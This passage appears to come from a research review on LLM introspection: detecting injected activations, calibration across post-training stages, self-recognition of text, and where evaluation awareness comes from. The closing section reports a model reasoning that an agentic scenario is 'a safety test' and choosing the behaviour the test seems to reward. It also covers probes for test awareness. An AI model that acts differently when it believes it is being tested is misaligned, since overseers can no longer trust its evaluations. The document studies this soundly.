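The prompt contained two copies of the same sentence, labeled A and B. The researchers perturbed the attention and MLP outputs of every layer at the words of one copy, then asked the model which sentence was perturbed. They counted only the next token as the answer. All eight assistants, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, reached around 80% accuracy or more at suitable perturbation strengths, and most reached 100%.

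Several simpler explanations failed. The models could still answer unrelated questions about the sentences, as an earlier section described, so the disturbance did not just bias them toward choosing the disturbed sentence. Nor did it reveal the sentence by making it look improbable. In most models, disturbing the second copy made its words more probable, perhaps because the prompt had announced a perturbation. But the models also succeeded without that announcement, and most still reached 90% accuracy with sentences only three tokens long.

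The researchers then repeated the test on each stage of OLMo 3.1 32B. The base model scored above chance, and every later checkpoint scored above 95%. When the researchers compared only the scores for "A" and "B", the base model was almost perfect too. Post-training may therefore have done little more for this task than make the model answer in the expected format.

The ability appeared late in pretraining. Accuracy stayed around chance for most of the ten pretraining checkpoints and rose only in the last ones, although the model could answer easy questions about undisturbed sentences well before then. The released base model was more accurate still, but after the last of those checkpoints it had also gone through mid-training, which included assistant-style data, and a stage of training on long texts. Training on ordinary documents may therefore not explain all of the improvement. The improvement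 may also have begun earlier than these results suggest, because the researchers chose the strengths of the disturbance using the finished model, and the same disturbance might disrupt an earlier checkpoint more.

### The same disturbance with a yes-or-no question

Fornasiere and colleagues also showed the models one sentence and asked whether a perturbation had been applied. OLMo's base model answered at chance with or without a perturbation. It correctly answered questions about what the sentence said, so it could use the answer format. After SFT, it answered yes more often as the perturbation grew stronger. DPO then made yes answers less common, and RL reduced them slightly further.

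One possible reason is that safety training teaches a model to deny having unusual internal states. The researchers tested this with questions that have no right answer, such as whether a coin they had flipped earlier landed on heads. DPO reduced yes answers to these questions more than yes answers to questions about the perturbation, but it did not change answers to questions where the correct answer was plainly yes. This means DPO made OLMo more inclined to say "No" whenever the answer was unclear, whatever the subject.

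The evidence that this stricter criterion left the model's sensitivity intact is better for noise than for dropout. The SFT and DPO checkpoints were tested over nearly the same range of noise strengths, but over different ranges of dropout rates, starting at 6% for SFT and 26% for DPO.

A strict or lenient threshold can't easily explain why the base model fails one test and passes the other. In signal detection theory, a judge that picks the right one of two sentences 95% of the time has a $d'$ of

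$$\sqrt{2}\,z(0.95)\approx 2.33$$

With the best threshold, the same judge should classify about 88% of single sentences correctly ($\Phi(2.33/2)$). OLMo's base model was nearly perfect on the first task but stayed at 50% on the second.

The calculation assumes that both tasks use the same evidence, which may be wrong. With two copies of a sentence, a model can compare them directly and needs no baseline for normal activations. Alternatively, the base model may have had some evidence but answered out of habit. The yes and no options appeared in random order, so a model that always chose "A" would answer yes half the time. Graded scores for the two options could reveal sensitivity hidden by such a habit.

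### Information that comes long before the answer

Models have the information needed to find an altered sentence far earlier than they can report which one it is. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine short numbered sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly." They added a vector to the words of one sentence and asked the model which sentence had been altered. Half of the trials used concept vectors and half used random directions. They took the highest-scoring digit from 1 to 9 as the model's answer, so guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

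The researchers also trained a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from the activation at the prompt's last position. The probe learned from 288 labeled trials, while the model received no examples.

| Checkpoint | Layer of injection | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0 | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
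| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

The second checkpoint had completed only about 0.15% of the main pretraining run. Between that checkpoint and the released model, the probe hardly improved, but the accuracy of the model's answers rose from chance to nearly 90%. Later training seems to have taught the model to report information it already represented internally. However, a model trained on so little text might fail any question in this form, so its early failure is weak evidence about self-report specifically.

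The untrained network, whose weights were random, is the most useful control. The probe still did far better on it than the 11.3% it reached with shuffled labels. Even random attention layers mix information from earlier positions into later ones, so a large change to one sentence leaves traces further on. Rubin and colleagues confirmed this in three other random networks, using a list of sentences with no instructions or question. A probe identified the altered sentence 31.5% of the time immediately after the list and 21.5% 256 tokens later, compared with about 11% without an injection. The trace disappeared when they blocked attention from the altered sentence.

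A successful probe is therefore partly evidence about the transformer's design. But training made the traces much easier to read. When the injected vector was only as long as a typical activation, the probe's accuracy rose from 18.3% in the untrained network to 76.9% after 8.4 billion tokens.

The fall to 37.7% when the injection moved from layer 0 to layer 6 shows that comparisons between checkpoints can depend on the layer chosen. Someone who had tested only layer 6 would have judged the base model much less capable. The main setting also favored the released base model, because Rubin and colleagues tried many combinations of layer and strength and chose the one at which that model answered best. In that setting, the injected vector was four times as long as a typical activation.

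### Which results conflict?

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that OLMo's reports of injected thoughts first beat false alarms after DPO. That seems to contradict a base model that locates disturbances, but the tests differ in almost every respect:

| Question | Disturbance | Answer and measure | Base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | Concept vector at one middle layer | Free text, hits minus false alarms | No detection | No detection | Some detection, few false alarms |
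| Was this sentence perturbed? | Noise or dropout in every layer | One letter, rate of yes | Chance | Yes rises with strength | Fewer yes answers |
| Which of two sentences? | Noise or dropout in every layer | One letter, share correct | Above chance | Above 95% | Above 95% |
| Which of nine sentences? | Concept or random vector at an early layer | One digit, share correct | 89.6% | Not tested | Not tested |

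The base model failed both questions about whether a disturbance had occurred but passed both questions about where it had occurred. Fornasiere and colleagues used the same disturbances for both kinds of question, so the type of disturbance can't explain the difference. The claim that introspection arises in pretraining doesn't conflict with the claim that it arises at DPO, because the two claims are about different abilities.

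The SFT results are harder to reconcile. The SFT checkpoint does not distinguish injected trials from controls on one measure, but it responds to the strength of a disturbance on the other. At least two explanations are plausible, and they have different implications for DPO.

The first explanation, raised in the previous section, is that the SFT checkpoint was already sensitive to injected concepts, but false alarms and garbled replies hid it. Garbling doesn't matter when the answer is a single letter. DPO would then have mainly revealed an existing ability by making the model stricter about reporting them. DPO's effect on the coin-flip questions supports this explanation, and a general preference for "No" under uncertainty would also fit Gemma's gate features.

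The second explanation is that noise in every layer is easier to detect than one vector in one layer. SFT would then have taught the model to answer "yes" to obvious disturbances, and DPO would have extended this to subtler ones. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by swapping the tests, which nobody appears to have done. They would ask the SFT checkpoint the lettered question about injected concepts and the open question about noise.

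### When a "no" hides a detected injection

If DPO teaches a model to say "No" when uncertain, an assistant's denial is weak evidence that it detected nothing. Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found an example of this in *Latent Introspection*. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct only while it processed an opening exchange whose wording they had fixed, then removed the injection and asked the model about it. The model could use only what its attention layers had stored about the earlier tokens, since the injection had stopped and it had not written any strange words that could give the concept away.

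With a plain question, the injection raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.2% to just 0.3%. But the logit lens showed a signal in the intermediate layers, starting around layer 48 of 64. In these readings, the probability of "yes" on injected trials came close to 100% around layer 60, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

Changing the prompt made much of this signal appear in the model's answers. When the researchers added a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's study, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only 0.8% without one. Filler text of the same length had little effect on answers to this question.

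Whether the document helps depends on the question and the model. When the researchers asked whether a concept seemed "particularly salient", without mentioning injection into activations, the model's average accuracy over injected and control trials was 68% with no document and 84% with the filler text. For Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy on the original question from 75.2% to 37.9%. The document may remove one model's reason to deny an injection but give another model a reason to deny it.

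Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that the late suppression could come from post-training, from pretraining text in which AIs rarely introspect, or from the strangeness of the question. They didn't test these explanations or run a base model. The OLMo results make the first explanation more plausible, but they suggest that post-training teaches general caution rather than a specific habit of denying inner states.

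*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found a larger gap between activations and answers. When asked whether someone had altered their computation, eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters had a pooled AUC of 0.5007, almost exactly chance. In two of the models, a linear probe detected the alterations with 75.0% and 95.8% accuracy. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence separated altered from unaltered trials with an AUC of 0.647. A model fine-tuned for this kind of report got all 200 of its trials right, which shows that the test can be passed.

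Ferrara altered individual parts of the computation, such as one attention head or one position in the residual stream, and concludes that current open models cannot introspect on this class of event. The conclusion may not extend to broader changes, since most of the models in Fornasiere and colleagues' study reported noise applied throughout the network.

### Do models detect only that something is unusual?

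In the standard injected-thought test, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel separated the two claims in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding trials where they injected nothing and instead used an unusual prompt, which told the model that it was obsessed with some concept.

When the only choices were injection or no injection, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often answered injection on trials where the text had been manipulated. The researchers then added a third choice for manipulation through the text. Llama performed near chance and leaned toward answering injection, while Qwen mostly answered no intervention. Gemma 3 27B also failed with three choices, although it had largely passed the original test.

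The result with two answers is not very damaging, because neither answer describes an obsession planted by a prompt. The failure with three answers is more serious, since it suggests that the models didn't know where their unusual state came from. But a genuine monitor could know a state without knowing its source, as Singh and colleagues accept. *Did I See It or Think It?* tests source confusion differently, by asking the model to name the main object in an image and, separately, any injected concept. The model makes an error if it says that an injected airplane is visible.

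Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald make a related objection in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, arguing that models detect an injection without any access to its content. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model falsely reported an injection in control trials (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" 74.8% of the time. If Qwen had partial access to the content, its wrong guesses should have resembled the injected concept.

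Three further experiments separated detection from naming:

- The researchers replaced the model's earlier "Ok." with the concept word. Correct naming improved more than detection at every layer they compared, and false reports stayed at zero.
- They stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply. Detection hardly changed, but with injections in the later layers Qwen mentioned the concept much less often.
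- They measured when guesses appeared. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came after about 43 words when the injection was at layer 35.

The correct names therefore seem to come largely from the injection pushing the model toward the word as it writes. Lederman and Mahowald also found that, at one injection setting, Qwen said in 29% of coherent trials that it felt as though it had hands. At many layers, it was as likely to report that another model had received an injection as to report one in itself. Detection was more frequent than these false claims only at some layers and strengths, and Lederman and Mahowald based their case on those.

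Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report contrary evidence. They injected a concept into Qwen, removed the injection, and then asked the model to choose the concept from a shuffled list of nine. Its preferences, read from a late layer, carried up to 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the concept may remain active and make the model more likely to choose the matching option, without the model recognizing that the concept was injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their experiment can't rule this out.

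Noise is a cleaner test of content because neither dropout nor Gaussian noise stands for a word. Fornasiere and colleagues asked models which of the two had been applied. Qwen3 32B and Qwen3.8 27B became more accurate as either disturbance grew stronger. The same pattern appeared when the two were called "masking" and "jitter", but not with any of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "X" and "Y". These two models therefore seem to detect something about the kind of disturbance as well as its presence. The other six, including OLMo, did not show this ability without examples.

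Zou and colleagues answer the anomaly objection with their ten-word task, in which a model can also answer "none". They replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same length. The three models then named a position about as often as they did with no injection, and correct answers fell to between 0% and 6.7%. They conclude that the mechanism responds to the vector's content, since a general anomaly detector should react to any large disturbance.

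This seems to contradict both OLMo studies, in which models located random disturbances. With the injection at layer 6, Rubin and colleagues' base model located random directions 32.6% of the time and concept vectors 42.8% of the time, both well above chance. The option to answer "none" could explain much of the disagreement. When Zou and colleagues' Qwen and Llama models did name a position for a random direction, they were right about a quarter of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, though Gemma was never right. Qwen and Llama may therefore have retained some information about location, but often too little to name a position instead of answering "none".

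The comparison also favored concept vectors over random directions, because Zou and colleagues used concept vectors to choose the layer and strength and kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best, but did not select among the random directions. Their result is good evidence that these models report some disturbances more readily than others, but weaker evidence that they lack a general ability to detect anomalies.

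### What counts as introspection?

OLMo's base model already introspects under the loosest definition here, which comes from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. They require an accurate report that depends causally on the internal state and that an outsider could not produce without special access. The model's answer meets these conditions when it correctly identifies which of two identically worded sentences is noisy.

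Lederman and Mahowald also count it as introspection when a model detects an injection without identifying its content. They compare this with Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 account of human introspection, which they read as saying that people can sense that something unusual has occurred in their thinking and then invent an explanation. By this standard, a model that notices an injection and guesses "apple" is introspecting, even though its explanation is worthless. The test is therefore whether the model notices that something happened, and OLMo's base model did not report this when asked directly.

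Zou and colleagues follow Lindsey's four conditions and argue that anomaly detection can be the first step of introspection rather than an alternative to it. They need to show that a disturbance doesn't directly produce an answer. Their best evidence is that resetting one group of attention heads made the models answer "none" more often, even when another group still supplied the position. The models therefore control whether they report information they have. Nobody has run this experiment on a base model.

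Singh and colleagues set the strictest standard, which requires a state that represents another state as its subject. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain length would often be right, but it would not be monitoring itself by this standard. None of the experiments here, on base models or assistants, rules out a similar mechanism. Rubin and colleagues' untrained networks make this simpler explanation more credible, because a trace of the disturbance exists before the model has learned anything, and training may only need to teach it to read that trace.

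Better evidence would be a signal that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing, affects other behavior such as how cautiously the model answers, and can be distinguished from simple cues like activation length. Researchers could look for such a signal in OLMo by increasing the length of activations and changing their direction in separate tests. Comparing how the base, SFT and DPO checkpoints respond would show whether post-training does more than teach the model a new way to use information already present in the base model.

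## Does post-training improve a model's knowledge of what it knows and what it wrote?

Post-training makes a model's probabilities a worse guide to whether its answers are right. It also teaches the model to decline questions it can't answer, apparently using information the base model already had. It may help a model recognize its own writing, but the measured gains are small.

Researchers can study these abilities without disturbing the model's activations. Only calibration has results for every stage of post-training. The evidence on recognizing known names and a model's own text comes from comparing base models with finished assistants. Tests of whether models can predict their own behavior cover only assistants.

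### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and average the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

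Suppose three invented models answer the same 50 easy and 50 hard questions, and each gets 45 of the easy ones and 25 of the hard ones right:

| Model | Confidence, easy | Confidence, hard | ECE | AUC, right against wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 90% | 50% | 0 | 0.74 |
| E | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.50 |
| F | 98% | 80% | 0.19 | 0.74 |

Model E is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Model F is overconfident, yet its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as model D's does. Training can therefore damage a model's calibration without making its confidence any worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

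Early studies found that base models were well calibrated and that post-training made them less so. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) traces this view to sources including a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues and OpenAI's GPT-4 report. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), post-training worsens calibration even when accuracy improves.

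Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the finding to open questions, where a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 tests, nearly all base models, even very small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but assistants were often overconfident.

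Their explanation is that miscalibration would leave the pretraining loss higher than necessary. If a base model is 70% confident on some questions but right on only 60% of them, it can lower its loss by making its favorite answers less likely. To do so, it needs some representation, before it writes the first word, of the answer it is likely to give. Nakkiran and colleagues trained small adapters to predict a base model's own distribution of answers from the question alone, and the models that learned this easily were also better calibrated. The test covered only Qwen2.5 models on school math problems, but it suggests that pretraining produces a simple form of self-knowledge even without training text about the model.

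### How each stage changes confidence

Two studies followed confidence through successive checkpoints. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, tested OLMo 2 7B on trivia questions, measuring confidence both by the probability of the answer's tokens and by asking the model to state it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted answers with at least 95% probability from Tülu 3, an assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B:

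| Checkpoint | OLMo 2: ECE, token probability | OLMo 2: ECE, stated confidence | Tülu 3: answers with at least 95% confidence | Tülu 3: share of those that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | – | 6.8% | 4% |
| SFT | 0.163 | 0.300 | 14.4% | 8% |
| DPO | 0.196 | 0.227 | 24.1% | 12% |
| Final, after RL | 0.212 | 0.205 | 28.5% | 13% |

Huang and colleagues emphasize that confident errors were almost 14 times as common in the final model as in the base model. Much of the increase came from the final model giving confident answers about four times as often. The error rate among those answers also roughly tripled, from no more than 5%, which is the most a calibrated model could have, to well above that. The exact sizes of these increases are doubtful, because the study's tables list 23, 38 and 63 confident errors for the same base model on the same questions.

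The confidence implied by OLMo 2's token probabilities became less reliable during post-training, while the confidence the model stated became more reliable. The improvement may partly reflect better instruction-following, since stating confidence as a number requires understanding what the number means. Whether post-training "damages calibration" therefore depends on which kind of confidence is measured.

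Results for SFT differ between studies. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models built on Mistral 7B and found that the base and SFT versions were fairly well calibrated, and only the DPO version was clearly not. Tan and colleagues found that calibration in OLMo 2 was worse than in the base model after every stage of post-training. SFT uses the same type of loss as pretraining, so it should encourage calibration on text like its training data. But its example answers may state facts the model never learned, which could teach the model to answer confidently when it doesn't know the answer.

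The loss in DPO, a preference-training method, always falls a little further as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers grows, however large the gap already is. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of this by training Mistral 7B with DPO for ten passes through the data. The starting model made 1,615 confident errors. That number barely changed after the first pass, when it was 1,630, but rose to 2,409 after the eighth. When the researchers capped the gap, confident errors instead fell slightly, from 1,591 to 1,559.

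*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared SFT, DPO and RL by training copies of one Qwen3 4B assistant on the same data. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and RL made calibration worse. The rejected answers for DPO were random wrong labels or empty text, so the DPO result may not hold for ordinary preference data.

### Is the information lost?

Post-training seems to preserve most of the base model's information about its own accuracy. Tan and colleagues trained a linear map from an assistant's final-layer activations to its base model's, without using correct answers. When they applied this map and computed confidence with the base model's output layer, the final OLMo 2 model's expected calibration error on trivia fell from 0.212 to 0.031.

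Rescaling the assistant's own confidence with a single constant, fitted to labeled answers, worked equally well and gave an ECE of 0.029. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, was 0.194 after rescaling and 0.195 when the base model scored the assistant's answers. This score also penalizes confidence that fails to separate right answers from wrong ones, so the assistant appears to have kept about as much information as the base model about which answers were right. Its confidence was mainly on the wrong scale, as with model F.

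That result may be specific to the trivia set. On three other sets of open questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.16 and 0.23 even with the base model's scoring. Huang and colleagues also report a loss of sensitivity. Agreement among repeated answers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.78 in their base models and 0.51 in the assistants.

When a model reasons before answering, its confidence can be misleading at one point in the response and informative at another. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen2.5 7B assistant further SFT or RL on the same math problems. Before the RL version began to reason, its confidence ranked problems worse than chance, with an average AUC of 0.32. When confidence was measured after reasoning, restricting a majority vote to the RL version's most confident 10% of solutions raised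 accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but the same filter lowered the SFT version's accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4%.

RL may therefore have made the model's confidence useful only once there was a solution to judge. The low score at the start is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge, because it measures how sharply the model favors particular first words, which may have little to do with the problem's difficulty. The study included no base model.

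### Known and unknown names

Base models also distinguish names they know facts about from names they don't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 base models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They searched sparse autoencoders trained on the base models' activations for features that fired on only one of the two groups.

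They found general features of both kinds. One fired on both LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", and another on both the made-up player Wilson Brown and the made-up song "Turquoise Submarine". The features that worked best across all four types of name were in the middle layers.

The researchers then tested these features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which its developers had trained to decline questions it couldn't answer:

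- Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It could also make the model refuse questions about a famous player.
- Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals.
- Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown.

The removal test is the most informative because it suggests that the chat model normally relies on this direction when it refuses. The steering results are weaker evidence because the added vector was about twice as long as a typical activation. The effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

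Ferrando and colleagues also found a plausible original use for the features. Certain attention heads carry facts about a name to the end of the prompt, and they attend less to unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known names. A feature that helps control fact retrieval would be useful in pretraining, and post-training could then use it to trigger refusals.

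This is a good example of a connected capacity, because the base model already had the information and post-training made it affect the answers in a new way. It contrasts with refusals of harmful requests, where the base model's direction had little effect in the Llama 3.1 assistant. But the connection is incomplete, since Gemma leaned toward "Yes" when asked directly whether it knew a name, even for names it didn't know, and steering with these features shifted its answer only modestly. The study compared base models with finished assistants, so it can't show whether SFT or a later stage made the connection.

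### Recognizing one's own text

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, tested the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B. Each version saw a text together with the task that had prompted it and answered whether it had written the text. The researchers counted how often "Yes" was more probable for the model's own text than for a human's text on the same task:

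| Texts | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| BBC summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Wikipedia-based tasks | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of documents | 65.8% | 48.5% |

This measure compares probabilities, so a general reluctance to say yes can't explain the base model's failure. The chat model's ability is also weak. Its best result corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.58, and its result on the Wikipedia-based tasks was not significantly above chance.

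Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the chat model learned its own style during post-training. Their comparison of the base and chat models doesn't fully support this, because each model judged its own texts. The base model imitates human writing, so it may have no distinctive style to recognize. A useful control would be to have the base model identify the chat model's texts. When the researchers made all the texts the same length, the chat model largely lost its ability to distinguish its writing from that of other assistants, so it may recognize the style of assistants in general rather than its own.

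Newer commercial models often fail to recognize text they wrote. In a pilot by Laubrock, four of these models judged whether German chat messages came from a human or an AI. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written the AI messages. With each of five prompts, GPT-5.4 labeled at most 7% of its own messages as AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%.

The confidence ratings contained useful information that some of these answers did not. Depending on the prompt, Opus 4.6's ratings separated AI messages from human ones with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, and GPT-5.4's with an AUC of 0.53 to 0.73. Opus could often rank the messages correctly but used a very strict criterion for calling one AI-written. The pilot doesn't directly test self-recognition, because the messages were meant to pass as students' casual writing and the models were asked about AI authorship in general.

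Models' answers to direct questions about authorship also mostly reflect response habits. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), assistants judged whether they had written individual pieces of code. GPT-5 never said yes in 1,668 cases, while Grok and Gemini said yes in between 58% and 97% of cases. Yet balanced accuracy, which weights the model's own and others' code equally, was between 49% and 58% for every model and benchmark.

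A model's activations can reveal authorship better than its answers do. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) raised a Qwen model's average accuracy on single texts from 39% to 83% by classifying its final-layer activations instead of using its answers. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) also used activations to distinguish models' news summaries from human ones. However, when the model was given the original prompt, a simple measure of the text's predictability also worked almost perfectly. The activations may therefore distinguish two styles of writing without representing either as the model's own.

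### Recognizing the assistant's turn

In a conversation, a model doesn't need to recognize its style to identify its own messages, because the chat template labels each message with its source. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested whether models use this label. They placed the same text, which the model need not have written, in an assistant, user or system message, so only the assigned source differed.

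Of 25 open-weight models, 13 represented the assistant's message as distinct from the other two. Seven of these could also report which message was theirs, and none of the other 12 models could. Qwen3.8 27B, for example, gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for the assistant's message and at most 0.07 for the others.

The researchers then edited eight directions per layer that carried the distinction. Giving the assistant's message the values of a user message reduced the rate of "you" to at most 0.07 in all seven configurations. The reverse edit made the models claim a user's message as their own more often, though the size of the effect varied widely. In several configurations, the edits also changed the role the model took in a guessing game that included no questions about authorship, so the models use this representation for more than answering questions about themselves.

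The test depends on a chat template, so it has no direct equivalent for a base model. Because base models have little experience with the template's labels, post-training probably teaches models to treat the assistant's turn as their own. But it doesn't do so reliably, since 12 of the 25 models showed no distinct representation.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. Some overconfidence may therefore come from the assistant role rather than from how much the model knows.

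### Describing and predicting one's own behavior

Models can sometimes describe tendencies they acquired in fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o described itself as risk-seeking after it was fine-tuned on examples of risky choices that never named the trait. GPT-4o had already been post-trained as an assistant, so the result doesn't show whether a base model would do the same.

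Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, studied a much simpler tendency. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to use one of 50 arbitrary words as the first or second word of its response to each of 500 prompts. The model then became better at answering questions it had not been trained on, such as "What will my first word likely be?" Training links each prompt to a word, so a question that quotes the prompt could bring up that word without the model observing itself.

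A stricter test is whether a model predicts its own behavior better than other models can. Naphade and colleagues cite Binder and colleagues (2024) for the requirement that introspection draw on information unavailable in the training data. Their own benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks, all without written reasoning:

- Predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of its own response.
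- Predict which option it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning.
- Identify which of five similar prompts produced one of its responses.
- Guess a secret word from clues that another copy of the model wrote.

On average, models predicted their own behavior better than other models did (p = 0.021). GPT-5.2's predictions about ethical dilemmas were also closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers to the dilemmas themselves were.

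This advantage is evidence that a model has useful information about its own behavior, but not that it has a separate representation of itself. To predict the fifth word of its response, a model can begin the computation that would produce that response, which another model can't do. Asking for a prediction may also lead the model to process a dilemma more thoroughly. In Qwen3 32B, the prediction prompt spread attention over more of the text, and copying that attention pattern into the model when it answered directly reproduced about 24% of the shift between the two options.

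Introspect-Bench reports no results for base models. Its word-prediction task would be easy to adapt, since a few examples in plain text could show a base model what to predict. Running it on the OLMo checkpoints would show whether the advantage already exists after pretraining, as the calibration results suggest it might.

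## Where does awareness of being tested or graded come from?

The ability to tell tests from ordinary requests seems to begin in pretraining and improve during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). RL mainly makes a model mention tests and graders more often in its reasoning. OpenAI's o3, for example, began writing about tests far more often during RL that did not target safety.

"Awareness" covers several abilities here, and one case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (one model with two levels of safeguards) involves all of them. Claude was working as an agent in a pharmacy system when it found an order for warfarin, a blood thinner, at ten times the normal dose. The system was due to dispense it automatically, with no pharmacist on duty. Claude called the situation "a classic agentic safety test", considered what the correct behavior for the test would be, and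 decided to raise the alarm without changing the order. At least four things could lie behind this:

- Knowing that it is a language model, and that developers test such models. A model can know this without recognizing any particular test.
- Representing the input as a test. The model's activations differ between tests and ordinary requests, whether or not it writes anything about the difference.
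- Saying so, in its answer or its reasoning.
- Acting on it, by choosing the behavior that the test seems to reward.

### An older dispute about next-word prediction

Laine, Chughtai and colleagues compared base models with chat models in 2024, using their Situational Awareness Dataset of more than 13,000 questions. Some questions cover facts about language models. Others require the model to recognize its own writing or to identify whether a passage comes from pretraining, a test or real use. Chat models did better than their base models on this dataset, but not on tests of general knowledge.

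Post-training therefore seems to add something more specific than general ability. But many of the questions are about the model's identity, which developers teach directly during SFT, so a combined score can't show whether chat models are also better at recognizing tests. Nor can we tell which stage of post-training made the difference by comparing only base and chat models.

The result bears on an older dispute about whether next-word prediction rewards such awareness. Berglund and colleagues thought that a model with a detailed enough picture of the world would also learn about itself. The argument against this is that people wrote nearly all of the training text, so knowing that it is a language model rarely helps a model predict the next word. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argued in 2022 that the incentive comes from training on feedback, where a model that knows how people judge its answers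 can earn more reward.

Each side may be right about a different ability. A short word problem about apples is usually followed by a worked solution and a number, while a message asking for help with a household budget is usually followed by a conversation. Next-word prediction rewards a model for telling these apart, but not for concluding that somebody is testing it.

### What OLMo 3 represents at each stage

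In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a representation of being tested in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They compared the base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of OLMo 3 at 7B and 32B.

They computed a direction by averaging the difference in last-token activations across 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair suggested ordinary use, as in "You are talking to a real user:", and the other suggested a test, as in "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They then used the direction to separate 100 real user messages from 100 prompts in MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say things they believe are false.

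At the best layer, the AUC was above 0.7 in all six models (a $d'$ above about 0.74), while random directions stayed near 0.5. The OLMo base models could already separate the two groups. SFT improved the separation, and later stages left it about the same.

The direction followed a similar pattern, changing considerably during SFT and barely during DPO and RL. The base model's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the later ones at 7B and 0.83 at 32B, while the SFT, DPO and final directions had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another.

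This looks like an existing representation that got stronger rather than a new one. However, the probe read the prompt's last token, which in a chat template is a marker that base models have rarely seen. Some of the improvement at SFT could come from the model learning to gather information at that position.

Heidari and colleagues also had each checkpoint answer 1,000 MASK prompts three times, and GPT-5.4 rated how clearly each output showed awareness of a test. The "explicit" columns combine the two highest ratings, for outputs that clearly recognize a test or adapt to it:

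| Checkpoint | 7B: any sign | 7B: explicit | 32B: any sign | 32B: explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| SFT | 3.7% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 0.2% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Final | 3.2% | 0.2% | 6.1% | 0.1% |

The increase after the base model consists entirely of weak or ambiguous signs, such as a remark that the user "might be testing consistency here". Explicit awareness declined slightly, but it was so rare that the decline may mean little. The base models also answered without a separate reasoning phase, so they had less opportunity to mention a test.

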